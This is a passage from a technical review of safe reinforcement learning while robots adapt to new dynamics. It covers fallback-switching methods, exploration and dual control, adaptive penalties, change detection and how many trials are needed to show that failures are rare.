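The fallback takes over when the cost so far plus the pessimistic future cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and all costs are already discounted. If the cost so far is 4 and the pessimistic future cost is 5, the total is 9 and the learning policy acts. If later in the episode the cost so far is 6 and the pessimistic future cost is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the fallback takes over.

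The switch comes in time even though the estimate is already above 10, because the 4.5 is the cost of the learning policy's proposed action, which the agent never takes. One step earlier, the cost so far might have been 5.5 and the pessimistic future cost 4.2, made up of 0.5 for that step and 3.7 for the fallback afterwards. The total was 9.7, so the action passed. The 0.5 is now part of the cost so far, and the fallback can finish the episode for an expected total of at most 9.7. Every action that passes the check leaves enough of the budget for the fallback, on average over the states it might lead to.

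This argument works only if the fallback keeps control for the rest of the episode, as the proof requires. The pseudocode in the main text doesn't show this and appears to apply the rule afresh at every step. Keeping the fallback in control also distinguishes SOOPER from Recovery RL, which returns control to the task policy as soon as its proposed actions look safe again and doesn't track accumulated cost.

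### Practising in a model where the fallback ends the episode

The learning policy trains in simulated runs of the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without causing real failures. A simulated run ends whenever the switching rule would call the fallback. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from that point.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and the fallback would earn 20 points from there by taking a long detour. If the learning policy can find a route worth 35 points that never triggers the switch to the fallback, training favours that route. If the best route it can find without triggering the switch is worth 15, it does better to let the fallback take over. SAILR's fixed reward of −1 does not reflect how well the fallback would do.

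In tests with a cartpole and a simulated race car, a version of SOOPER without these early endings continued to incur high costs, because the policy got no feedback about triggering the fallback. With the early endings, the fallback took over less and less often.

The planned reward also includes a bonus proportional to $\sigma_n$, so uncertainty raises both an action's planned reward and its pessimistic cost in the safety check. The bonus is there because the best route may look too dangerous at first. For example, the fastest way past two obstacles may be a narrow gap between them, but the gap's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget while predictions of how sharply the car turns are still uncertain. The bonus encourages the car to try sharper turns in open space. As these turns reduce the uncertainty, the gap's pessimistic cost falls and may eventually come within the budget.

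### Two theorems

Let $\bar\pi_n$ be the combined behaviour of the learning policy and the fallback in episode $n$, and let $f$ be the true dynamics. The safety theorem states that

$$\mathbb{P}\left(J_c(\bar\pi_n,f)\le d \ \text{ for all } n=1,\dots,N\right)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected discounted cost of an episode. In words, it is very likely that every episode's behaviour meets the budget, including the first. The small probability $\delta$ covers the whole learning period and doesn't grow with the number of episodes. It is the chance that the set of plausible models excludes the truth.

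The other theorem concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy that meets the budget, $\pi^*$:

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[J(\pi^*,f)-J(\bar\pi_n,f)\right].$$

With the same high probability, and for some constant $K$,

$$R(N)\le K\sqrt{N}\;\Gamma^{7/2}.$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much the data can still reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ were constant and the regret grew as $10\sqrt N$, the agent would lose an average of 1 point per episode over 100 episodes, and 0.1 per episode over 10,000. The average loss shrinks towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$, which is true for some very smooth classes of dynamics but not for all. SAILR and ActSafe guarantee the reward of only the final policy, so the agent may earn very low reward while it is still learning.

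### Failures that the budget allows

The safety theorem limits only the expected cost, so it doesn't rule out catastrophic states. A policy with a 2% chance of a crash with a cost of 400 has an expected cost of 8, which is within a budget of 10. The switching rule can't undo such a crash. If the cost so far is 3 and a collision adds 400, the fallback takes over only after the collision.

Discounting allows further failures late in an episode. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a cost so far of 4, the rule would let the learning policy act at step 500 even with a pessimistic future cost of 900, because discounting reduces that to 5.9. A designer can avoid this by using short episodes or setting $\gamma$ very close to 1, but raising $\gamma$ makes $\lambda$ larger.

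A robot that breaks the first time it falls would need two extensions that the researchers name as open problems: constraints that hold with high probability in particular states, and learning without resets.

### Could an operator check the assumptions?

The model must be *calibrated*, meaning that the true dynamics lie within its predicted range for every state and action, in every episode. An operator can test this on new real transitions. If none of 1,000 falls outside the range, the error rate in similar conditions is probably below 0.3%. But this test covers only states the robot has visited, and the theorem requires the range to be right in unvisited states too. A limit on the simulator's error has to be right before the first episode, when there may be no real data to test it on. SOOPER's practical version estimates uncertainty from how much the models in an ensemble disagree. The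 researchers found this reliable in their experiments, but Shahid and Fleming's tests showed that ensembles can be overconfident even when the dynamics stay the same.

The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known constants. A small change in state or action must produce only a limited change in the outcome, and the designers must know the limit. Suppose two starting positions 1 centimetre apart lead to positions 3 centimetres apart after one step. The constant is then at least 3, but no number of such tests can rule out a ratio of 30 elsewhere. Contact is a particular problem because a wheel 1 centimetre from the edge of a stair and a wheel just over it will move very differently. The proof also needs a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics, expressed as a norm in a space of functions. An operator can't measure this norm on a robot, and it would be hard to justify a particular value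 on physical grounds.

Designers can test whether a fallback is safe under every plausible model by running it in many simulators, although random sampling may miss the worst one. They can also test it on the real robot, but ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% takes about 300 failure-free runs. Any failures in these runs should count as part of adaptation, because the runs take place in the target environment.

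This assumption is the easiest to make more plausible, because designers can choose a slower fallback. The researchers tested SOOPER with three fallback policies, each with a different level of caution, on a simulated navigation task. It stayed within its budget and reached near-optimal performance with all three, so extra caution at the start need not limit the final result. The reward theorem also requires the fallback to incur no more cost than the best policy from any state. If it incurs more somewhere, the safety argument can still hold, but the agent may settle for the best policy it can reach safely with that fallback.

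The theorems also assume that the noise is bell-shaped and adds to the next state. The simulations instead disturbed the robot's commands by random amounts of up to a quarter of the maximum command. SOOPER still met its budget, so this assumption seems less critical than the others.

### From simulated tasks to a real race car

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback had trained on. The tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, and driving past obstacles. Most changes affected a physical parameter, such as the length of the pole. In the race car task, as in SPiDR's tests, only the target simulator included tyre forces.

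The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for learning under a cost budget, CRPO and Primal-Dual, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. All four methods started from the same trained policy, and each ran with five random seeds. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in every task. Its reward improved at least as much as that of any other method that met the budget.

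These costs are averages over batches of 128 episodes. Averages suit a theorem about expected cost, but they can obscure a rare, severe failure, since one episode with a cost of 1,000 adds only 7.8 to the batch average. The experiments did measure costs without discounting, so late failures counted in full.

The fallback can also speed up learning. In another simulated test, a robot had to reach a goal half as large as the one it had trained on. SOOPER used the old policy as its fallback and learned faster than SAILR, whose fallback braked. Both stayed within the constraint. Versions that trained a new policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

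The real-world test of SOOPER used a remote-controlled race car that chose a new action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the controls and the motion-capture system made the task harder. The car started with a policy trained in a simulator and continued to learn on the real track, in five runs with different random seeds. SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the starting policy and met the cost constraint throughout learning.

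This is some of the most direct evidence that a policy can improve on real hardware without exceeding a cost budget along the way. But the budget did not prohibit collisions. As in SPiDR's test, the cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little to the total. The results are averages over five runs of one task, so they provide little evidence about rare failures. The car also improved within the constraint in a repeat of the experiment, again with five seeds, that started from a policy trained on 25,000 steps of real driving.

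### A guarantee for the old task

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) also promises safety during learning, but in the old environment (the source task), where a policy may forget how to behave safely while it adapts to a new one.

Designers first label every dangerous combination of state and action in the source task. In the *Frozen Lake* test environment, for example, an agent moves around a grid with holes in the ice, and any move into a hole is dangerous. SafeAdapt then looks for a range for each weight of the policy network. With any combination of weights within these ranges, the policy must pick a safe action in every state where a dangerous one exists. During adaptation, SafeAdapt moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. If a weight's range is 0.47 to 0.53 and an update raises it to 0.58, SafeAdapt sets it to 0.53.

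The proof shows that the policy's most probable move is safe, which is enough because the agent always takes that move at deployment. Suppose two of four possible moves are safe and the policy gives them a combined probability above 2/3. At least one safe move then has a probability above 1/3, while the two dangerous moves together have less than 1/3, so the most probable move must be safe. SafeAdapt calculates a lower limit on the safe moves' combined probability over the whole range of weights, so it doesn't have to test each policy separately.

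Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on a four-by-four Frozen Lake, with holes in different places in the source and target tasks. They compared it with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages but doesn't forbid changes to weights that mattered in the source task. The figures are averages over ten random seeds.

| After adapting to the new lake | Dangerous states handled safely in the old lake | Safe runs in the old lake | Success in the new lake |
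|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the other environment, a five-by-five grid with safe and poisoned apples, the difference was smaller. Unrestricted training and EWC each handled 93% of the dangerous states safely, compared with 100% for SafeAdapt, but none of the three ate a poisoned apple when run on the old task. SafeAdapt matched the reward of unrestricted training in the new task. On larger lakes, up to eight by eight, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe in the old task and did slightly worse in the new one.

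The method needs a complete list of dangerous states, which is possible on a small grid but not for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Its guarantee would be useful for a robot that moves back and forth between two warehouses and must not forget the first while learning the second.

But the guarantee places no limit on failures in the second warehouse. A move that was safe in the old lake may lead straight into a hole in the new one, and the agent can fall in many times before it learns to avoid it. The reported results for the new lake cover reward and success after adaptation, not how often the agent fell while adapting. The guarantee would carry over only if the source task's list already included every action that is dangerous in the target. For a car wider than any in training, the old list would be missing some dangerous actions near the edge of the road.

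## When can the agent stop being cautious?

A cautious agent gives up reward, so it should become less cautious once the new environment turns out to be safe. But if it avoids a risky action, it collects no data on that action and has no better reason to try it later. CARL's most cautious setting produced an agent like this, a car that often would not turn.

Feldbaum described the conflict around 1960 and called it *dual control*. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that a controller of an uncertain system has to steer the system and also probe it to learn how to steer it better later. An ideal balance exists in principle, but it is generally too hard to compute.

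### The driver who never brakes hard

The robot car from the earlier example has to stay at 33 km/h until it knows its stopping distance from 36 km/h, which could be anywhere from 8 to 12 metres. In ordinary traffic it brakes early and gently, slowing by 2 metres per second each second. Every car in that range can do this, so the robot car learns nothing about how hard it can brake, even from a thousand gentle stops. It therefore stays at 33 km/h indefinitely, even if 40 km/h would be safe.

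The car can end the deadlock with a short test. On an empty road at 20 km/h, it brakes as hard as it can for half a second. Its speed drops by 2.1 m/s if its brakes are the worst in the range and by 3.1 m/s if they are the best, a difference that a sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s easily detects. The test takes less than 3 metres of road. Even on the icy road in the earlier example, the car could stop from 20 km/h in under 10 metres.

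A planner that looks only one step ahead would never choose this test, because its only immediate effect is a delay. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a system that has one unknown number. In a simplified version, a cart is at distance $x$ from its target, and a push of size $u$ from its motor moves it to

$$x' = x + bu + \xi.$$

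The agent doesn't know the motor's strength $b$. Its belief about $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise $\xi$ has variance $Q$. The push that minimises the expected squared distance after one step, and the variance that remains after the push, are

$$u = -\frac{\mu x}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 Q}{u^2\sigma^2 + Q}.$$

Suppose the cart is 1 metre away, $\mu$ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of half a metre, and $\sigma$ is 3, so the motor may be wired backwards. The cautious push has a size of only 0.1 and reduces $\sigma$ from 3 to 2.6. A push of size 1, which would be right if $b$ were exactly 1, reduces $\sigma$ to 0.5, but the expected squared distance afterwards is 9.25. It is 1.15 after the cautious push and 1.25 with no push. As $\sigma$ grows, the cautious push shrinks towards zero, and the agent neither acts nor learns.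 Engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*.

A planner has to look at least two steps ahead to find any benefit in a probe. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the best first push is somewhat above or below zero. Even for this tiny problem, they had to estimate the answer by random sampling because the necessary averages have no closed-form solution.

Probing can be brief. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller that adds a random element to its input only when it has too little data, and otherwise acts on its best estimate. In a simulated unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile, then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the unknown parameters. The method assumes that only the effect of the input is unknown, and that it lies within known limits. Its guarantee bounds the total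 size of the system's deviations and inputs relative to outside disturbances, rather than keeping the system out of particular dangerous states.

Another option is to probe first and then design a controller that tolerates the remaining uncertainty. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes this approach as particularly appealing. It requires somewhere safe to probe, so it suits a car with access to an empty car park but not a robot that has to start on the factory floor.

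### When there is no gentle test

The brake test works because the car can survive a bad result, keep driving afterwards, and learn what it needs to know from the result. Some dangers can't be tested this way. Ice near the shore of a lake may hold a robot that would fall through in the middle. A short stop at 20 km/h doesn't show whether the brakes will overheat on a long descent. In these cases the agent can stay cautious, get information from a person or from another robot's records, or take a risk that somebody has agreed to accept.

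Sometimes the agent doesn't need accurate estimates of its new environment's parameters. For example, a car that never has to exceed 33 km/h has little need to test its brakes. Vernade and colleagues point out that accurate estimates of a system's parameters usually require inputs that disturb it, but that many adaptive controllers keep a system on track without such inputs because they learn only what the task requires.

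### Keeping the rule and letting predictions narrow

CARL relaxes only as its predictions narrow. A simple version of this idea charges each action a penalty that shrinks with the number of times $n$ the agent has tried it in that state. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma, Shen, Bastani and Jayaraman, derives such a penalty for problems with finitely many states and actions:

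$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability $1-\delta$, $u$ is at least as large as the model's error, measured as total variation distance, for every state and action. When this bound holds, any policy that stays within its cost budget in the model, with a suitable multiple of $u$ added to the cost, also stays within budget in the real environment.

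This penalty falls slowly. For an 8-by-8 grid with four moves and $\delta$ at 10%, it is about $8.6/\sqrt n$. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the penalty is uninformative until the agent has tried a move 74 times in the same square. The researchers' grid experiment collected 15,000 samples, or about 59 for each combination of square and move. An agent with the full penalty would therefore have been close to maximum caution when the experiment ended. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy meets the budget. In practice, they use $\kappa/\sqrt n$ with an adjustable weight $\kappa$.

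With a fixed $\kappa$, an agent may never relax, because $n$ stays at zero for any action it avoids. SOOPER's exploration bonus is one remedy. An agent can also stay cautious too long if its model mistakes hidden differences between cars for noise, because the model may keep predicting a wide range of outcomes long after the car has become familiar. The agent relaxes too early if the predictions become narrow but wrong, as with the five models that all predicted a 10-metre stop on ice. Accidents then affect the rule only through the slow retraining of the model.

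### Adjusting the penalty after each episode

Ma and colleagues' full method, CAP, does respond to accidents. It plans with the cost $c + \kappa u$ and changes $\kappa$ after every episode:

$$\kappa_{t+1} = \max\left\{0,\ \kappa_t + \alpha\left(J_c(\pi_t) - C\right)\right\}.$$

$J_c(\pi_t)$ is the real cost of the latest policy, which in larger problems is measured from a single episode. $C$ is the cost limit, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 10 and $\alpha$ at 0.01, an episode that costs 30 raises $\kappa$ from 1 to 1.2. If the next episode costs 5, $\kappa$ falls to 1.15.

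Ma and colleagues tested CAP on a half-cheetah with a speed limit of half the average speed of an unrestricted expert. Training lasted 100 episodes.

| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| Fixed at 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adjusted by CAP | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

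With a fixed weight of 10 the agent was too cautious and never learned to run, while at 0.1 it wasn't cautious enough and went over the limit in most episodes. CAP earned a third more reward than the best safe fixed weight, but committed one or two violations. The comparison makes CAP's caution look a little better than it is, because the penalty here came from the noise the models predicted, not from their disagreement. Noise needn't shrink as the agent learns, so most of the relaxation had to come from $\kappa$.

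In 100 random grid worlds, none of CAP's policies reportedly exceeded the limit, while an average of 10.2 out of 30 did without a penalty. Returns were almost the same with and without the penalty. However, the appendix attributes an unusually high return in the first round to the possibility that the first policy breaks the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the report that none did.

Feedback of this kind works well for a cost like speed, which the agent can measure in every episode and whose limit it can exceed slightly without harm, but it suits rare catastrophes much less. Suppose a crash costs 1, the limit is 0.01 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each episode without a crash lowers $\kappa$ by 0.001, so 1,000 safe episodes take it from 1 to zero, whether the agent was safe because the environment is harmless or because it was careful. Only a crash raises $\kappa$ again. If $\kappa$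 settles at a positive level, crashes occur at exactly the permitted rate at that level. This feedback therefore relaxes caution too early for a robot that breaks in its first fall.

Setting the limit to zero produces the other error. Costs are never negative, so the update can then never lower $\kappa$. Ma and colleagues used a limit of zero in a car-racing task where any skid counted as a violation. CAP's agent skidded in 93 of 200 episodes, compared with 30 for an agent with a fixed weight of 1, though the fixed-weight agent earned less than a third as much reward. In both experiments the agent learned from scratch in one environment, so neither tested a policy that had trained in simulation and then met new dynamics.

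### Moving from the worst outcomes to the average

Han and Feng let caution depend on how much data the agent has, so it can relax without first having an accident. Besides estimating the hidden variable $z$, their agent learns the whole distribution of future costs. If $Z_c(s,a,z;\tau)$ is the cost that a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes don't exceed, the agent judges an action by

$$Q_c^{\eta}(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U[\eta,1]}\left[Z_c(s,a,z;\tau)\right].$$

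At $\eta=0$ this is the ordinary expected cost. At $\eta=0.9$ it is the average cost over the worst 10% of outcomes, which is CVaR with a tail fraction of $1-\eta$. The agent starts with a high $\eta$ and lowers it as data accumulate.

To choose $\eta$, Han and Feng compare two quantities. A wrong estimate of $z$ after $N$ transitions can add up to $L_c\,\epsilon(N)$ to the expected cost. Let $\Delta_c(\eta,\hat z)$ be the amount by which the cautious policy lowers the cost below that of the ordinary policy. The agent is safe in expectation if

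$$\Delta_c(\eta,\hat z) \ge L_c\,\epsilon(N).$$

Suppose an error in the estimate could add 2 to the cost. The agent then needs an $\eta$ that lowers the cost by at least 2. If more data reduce the possible extra cost to 0.4, a smaller $\eta$ is enough. Han and Feng calculate all three quantities in simulation beforehand, so on the robot $\eta$ depends on the number of transitions.

The trained policy doesn't change. For each action $a_0$ that it proposes, the agent checks whether $Q_c^\eta$ is within the budget. If not, a few small adjustments produce a safer action $a_{\text{ref}}$ nearby, and the agent carries out

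$$a_\eta = a_0 + \eta\,(a_{\text{ref}}-a_0).$$

This takes less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that acts 20 times a second. But $\eta$ now weakens the correction in two ways. At $\eta = 0.25$, the agent considers a milder set of outcomes and moves only a quarter of the way to the safer action, so the action it takes may still exceed the budget.

The agent trained in 2,048 simulated environments and was tested in 64 new ones, with ten random seeds each. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting objects. In the driving task, an automated car followed a human driver in a line of traffic, and the cost measured how close it came to a rear-end collision. The car's brakes had 50% to 100% of their default strength in training and 20% to 50% in the tests, so most of the tests were harder than the proof allows for.

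| Method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Estimate of $z$, no added caution | 10.1 | 54 | not tested | not tested |
| Estimate of $z$, changing $\eta$ | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

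Only the full method met both limits. But in navigation, the estimate of $z$ alone reduced the cost from 29.6 to 10.1. The changing $\eta$ reduced it by another 1.3, less than the reported spread of 1.5 in the results without it. It mainly helped at the start, when the cost would otherwise have exceeded the limit. In driving, the average cost was 16.8 with a reported spread of 3.3, so individual runs may well have exceeded 20.

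The guarantee is also weakest at the start. The proof shows that a suitable $\eta$ exists once the agent has enough transitions, and the first few steps may come before that. Han and Feng recommend cautious calibration values, such as a high percentile of the estimation error, but they used medians to keep the implementation simple. Half of the simulators have an error larger than the median, so the margin may be too small in many environments.

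With this method, the agent nearly always becomes less cautious, because $N$ grows with every step. In the experiments, $\eta$ levelled off near 0.25, so the agent stayed slightly cautious. Values below that did not lower the cost further. The greater danger is that the agent relaxes too early. A hundred transitions of gentle cruising reduce $\eta$ as much as a hundred that include a hard stop, even if the agent still doesn't know how strong the brakes are. If the real environment lies outside the training range, the estimate may never become accurate, but $\eta$ still falls as $N$ grows.

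### What if the environment changes again?

All three rules handle a second change badly. After a car has made 1,000 stops on dry roads, its count-based penalty is about 3% of what it was after the first stop, and it is still that low on the first icy morning. CAP raises its penalty only after an unsafe episode. Han and Feng assume the real environment is fixed, so their formula treats every new transition as further evidence about that one environment. If it gives equal weight to 900 dry transitions and 100 icy ones, the estimate moves only a tenth of the way from dry to icy. Han and Feng suggest a detector for sudden changes as future work.

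A change detector compares what the model predicts with what happens. One standard version, called CUSUM, keeps a running total of unusually large errors:

$$S_t = \max\left\{0,\ S_{t-1} + |e_t| - k\right\}.$$

The error $e_t$ is measured in standard deviations, and the detector raises an alarm when the total $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Let $k$ be 1.5 and $h$ be 5. Ordinary errors average about 0.8, which is below $k$, so $S_t$ usually stays near zero. In the earlier example of braking on ice for 0.2 seconds, the error is 6.7, and the detector raises the alarm at once. If the brakes are only 20% weaker, the error averages 2 and $S_t$ grows by about 0.5 with each stop, so the alarm takes around ten stops.

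When the change detector raises an alarm, the agent can return to its initial level of caution and give old data less weight. Lowering the detector's threshold catches small changes sooner but causes more false alarms, and an agent that keeps resetting after false alarms may never become less cautious. The detector also works only if the agent's actions reveal the change. A car that cruises onto an icy road without braking gets no evidence of the ice, so it has to repeat its brake test from time to time.

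### Making the new dynamics feel familiar

A policy may not need to relearn if another controller can cancel the change. Vernade and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah. They trained a policy for a million steps, ran it for another 200,000, and then halved the friction-like damping in all six joints, as might happen after lubrication. The fixed policy's performance dropped sharply because its torques no longer suited the joints, although the gait it had learned was still good.

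In their alternative, the policy chooses desired joint angles $r$, and a low-level controller turns them into torques:

$$a = k_r r + k_\theta\theta + k_{\dot\theta}\dot\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the joint's angle and $\dot\theta$ is its speed. If the joint behaves like a damped spring with natural frequency $\omega$ and damping $\zeta$, its motion under this controller follows

$$\ddot\theta = k_r r - (\omega^2-k_\theta)\,\theta - (2\zeta\omega-k_{\dot\theta})\,\dot\theta.$$

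The effective damping is $2\zeta\omega-k_{\dot\theta}$. If lubrication reduces $2\zeta\omega$ from 0.4 to 0.2, changing $k_{\dot\theta}$ from 0 to −0.2 brings the effective damping back to 0.4. The controller makes this change automatically. It compares the joint's motion with the prediction of a simple model fitted to 200,000 steps of normal running, and adjusts $k_{\dot\theta}$ to reduce the difference. With this adjustment, the same policy ran well again. With a fixed low-level controller, the same policy did only slightly better than the original policy.

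The experiment favoured the method because the researchers knew that only the damping would change and let the controller adjust only the matching gain. They kept the adjustments very small to prevent instability. They also replaced the usual tracking error with a one-step prediction error, because the foot's contact with the ground made the tracking error uninformative. They acknowledge that this replacement gives up the theoretical guarantees for linear systems. They measured reward and did not count falls, so the result doesn't show how safe the robot was while the gain was still changing.

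The approach also depends on what control engineers call a *matching assumption*, that some setting of the controller can reproduce the old behaviour. A motor can make up for lost friction in a joint, but no controller can make a car on ice stop in 10 metres, because the tyres don't have enough grip. A policy that still plans for dry roads would need to become cautious again in that case.

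## How strong is the evidence that failures stay rare?

Most evidence for the methods so far consists of failure counts or average costs from a handful of runs. A low failure count is stronger evidence when it comes from more independent trials.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown failure probability $p$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

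$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or three weeks of non-stop work at one trial a minute. If the robot fails once, the required number rises to about 47,000.

Robot experiments are usually far smaller. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical number of real trials at 20 to 40. Even if no trial fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 trials, or 7% after 40. Other formulas give slightly different limits. For an event that never occurs in ten trials, the formula in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an upper limit of 28%, compared with 26% from the calculation above.

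Recent papers on robot evaluation recommend more trials, but mainly to measure ordinary success rates. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task, because with only ten, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 100 real trials, enough to measure a success rate to within ten points. It notes that RoboArena, a project with thousands of trials at seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

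Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. By the same calculation, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 per policy.

### Why a hundred episodes are not a hundred trials

The bound assumes that trials are independent and equally risky. Episodes within one adaptation are neither.

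Episodes differ in risk because the policy changes. If a robot has a 20% chance of falling in its first episode and never falls afterwards, its average failure rate over 100 episodes is 0.2%, but each new robot put into a new building still has a 20% chance of falling in its first episode.

Episodes that share an environment may not be independent trials. Suppose a robot adapts to ten buildings, with 100 episodes in each, and never falls. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the robot falls only on slippery floors, the experiment has tested only ten buildings' floors. At the same confidence level, up to 26% of buildings could have a floor that makes the robot fall. The repeated episodes do provide evidence about dangers that vary between episodes, such as a person stepping into the robot's path.

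The independent unit is a whole adaptation, from the first step to the last, in a freshly drawn environment. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of adaptations include a failure, a researcher needs to test about 300 environments without a failure. If the claim is about a training method rather than one finished policy, the researcher also has to repeat the pretraining each time. Even separate trials may not be fully independent. *Physical AI* points out that they can share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous running.

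### Five or ten seeds in one target

Zhang and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds in each target environment. A new seed changes the networks' starting weights and the planner's random draws, but not the width of the car. Ten adaptations without a failure at one width would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 26% of adaptations *at that width* include a failure. The other studies usually ran five seeds, and five adaptations without a failure would give a limit of 45%.

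The researchers chose the six widths rather than sampling them from the environments the method might meet. Testing chosen widths is a good way to find where a method breaks down, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail across the cars it might meet. In the simulated comparison in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the seeds also shared a starting policy, so the results don't show how often pretraining produces a bad one.

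Han and Feng came closer to the right design by testing in 64 new simulated environments. If none of 64 randomly drawn environments had produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.6%. But they reported average costs, which don't show how many environments produced failures.

### One experiment, several measures

Suppose robots A and B each adapt for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle. In its first episode, A gets stuck against a wall for 200 steps, then never touches an obstacle again. B brushes an obstacle for 2 steps in every other episode.

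| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a failure | 1% | 50% |
| Safety rate (episodes without a failure) | 99% | 50% |
| Total cost | 200 | 100 |
| Average cost per step | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Largest cost in one episode | 200 | 2 |
| Average cost of the last ten episodes | 0 | 1 |

Method A looks safer on the number of episodes with a failure and final behaviour, while method B looks safer on total cost and largest cost. The safety rate is 100% minus the share of episodes with a failure, and the average cost per step is the total cost divided by the number of steps. But the safety rate doesn't determine the total or largest cost, because it leaves out how bad each failure was. Readers therefore can't tell which method is safer by comparing a "safety rate of 99%" in one paper with a "total cost of 100" in another.

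The studies also differ in when an episode ends, which adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues ended driving episodes at the first catastrophe, while the episodes in MESA's data continued after one, so the same accident could count once in one study and many times in the other.

The measure can change even within one paper. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) present FARL, a method for reducing failures while a robot arm learns. In simulation they counted episodes with a failure, and FARL had 43.6% fewer than the same algorithm without protection. On the real arm they counted state-action pairs that involved a failure, and the reduction was 73.1%. The arm chose about five actions a second, so a two-second failure could count as about ten pairs. Shorter failures would also lower this count, so the larger reduction doesn't necessarily mean that FARL worked better on the real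 arm.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the average cost per step over all of training, along with the final policy's reward and cost. The average includes everything that went wrong during learning, but they acknowledge that early accidents affect it less when the run is long. If robot A ran for 1,000 episodes instead of 100, its average would fall to a tenth, even though its collision with the wall was just as severe. They also note that a run with large swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) makes a similar criticism of both final and average costs.

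Their own results show how much the final cost can leave out. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with an adjustable penalty for costs, finished with 2.6% of the constraint violation of the same algorithm without the penalty, but its average cost over training was 24.5% of the unpenalized algorithm's. The second figure includes cost within the permitted limit, which does not count as violation, but the first figure alone would still give an operator a poor idea of what happened during learning.

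### What the standard benchmarks test

Ray and colleagues used *Safety Gym*, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2019 to measure progress on agents that respect safety constraints during training. It has three simulated robots: a simple point-like machine, a car and a four-legged walker. They have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. By default, the benchmark records a 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and a 0 otherwise. Eighteen of the environments have constraints.

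Safety Gym changes the arrangement of objects at the start of every episode but keeps the robot's physics the same, so it tests whether an agent can learn to avoid obstacles in new places, but not whether it can cope with physical changes such as weaker brakes. It also has no fixed split between training and test layouts, so researchers studying adaptation have to add their own source and target environments.

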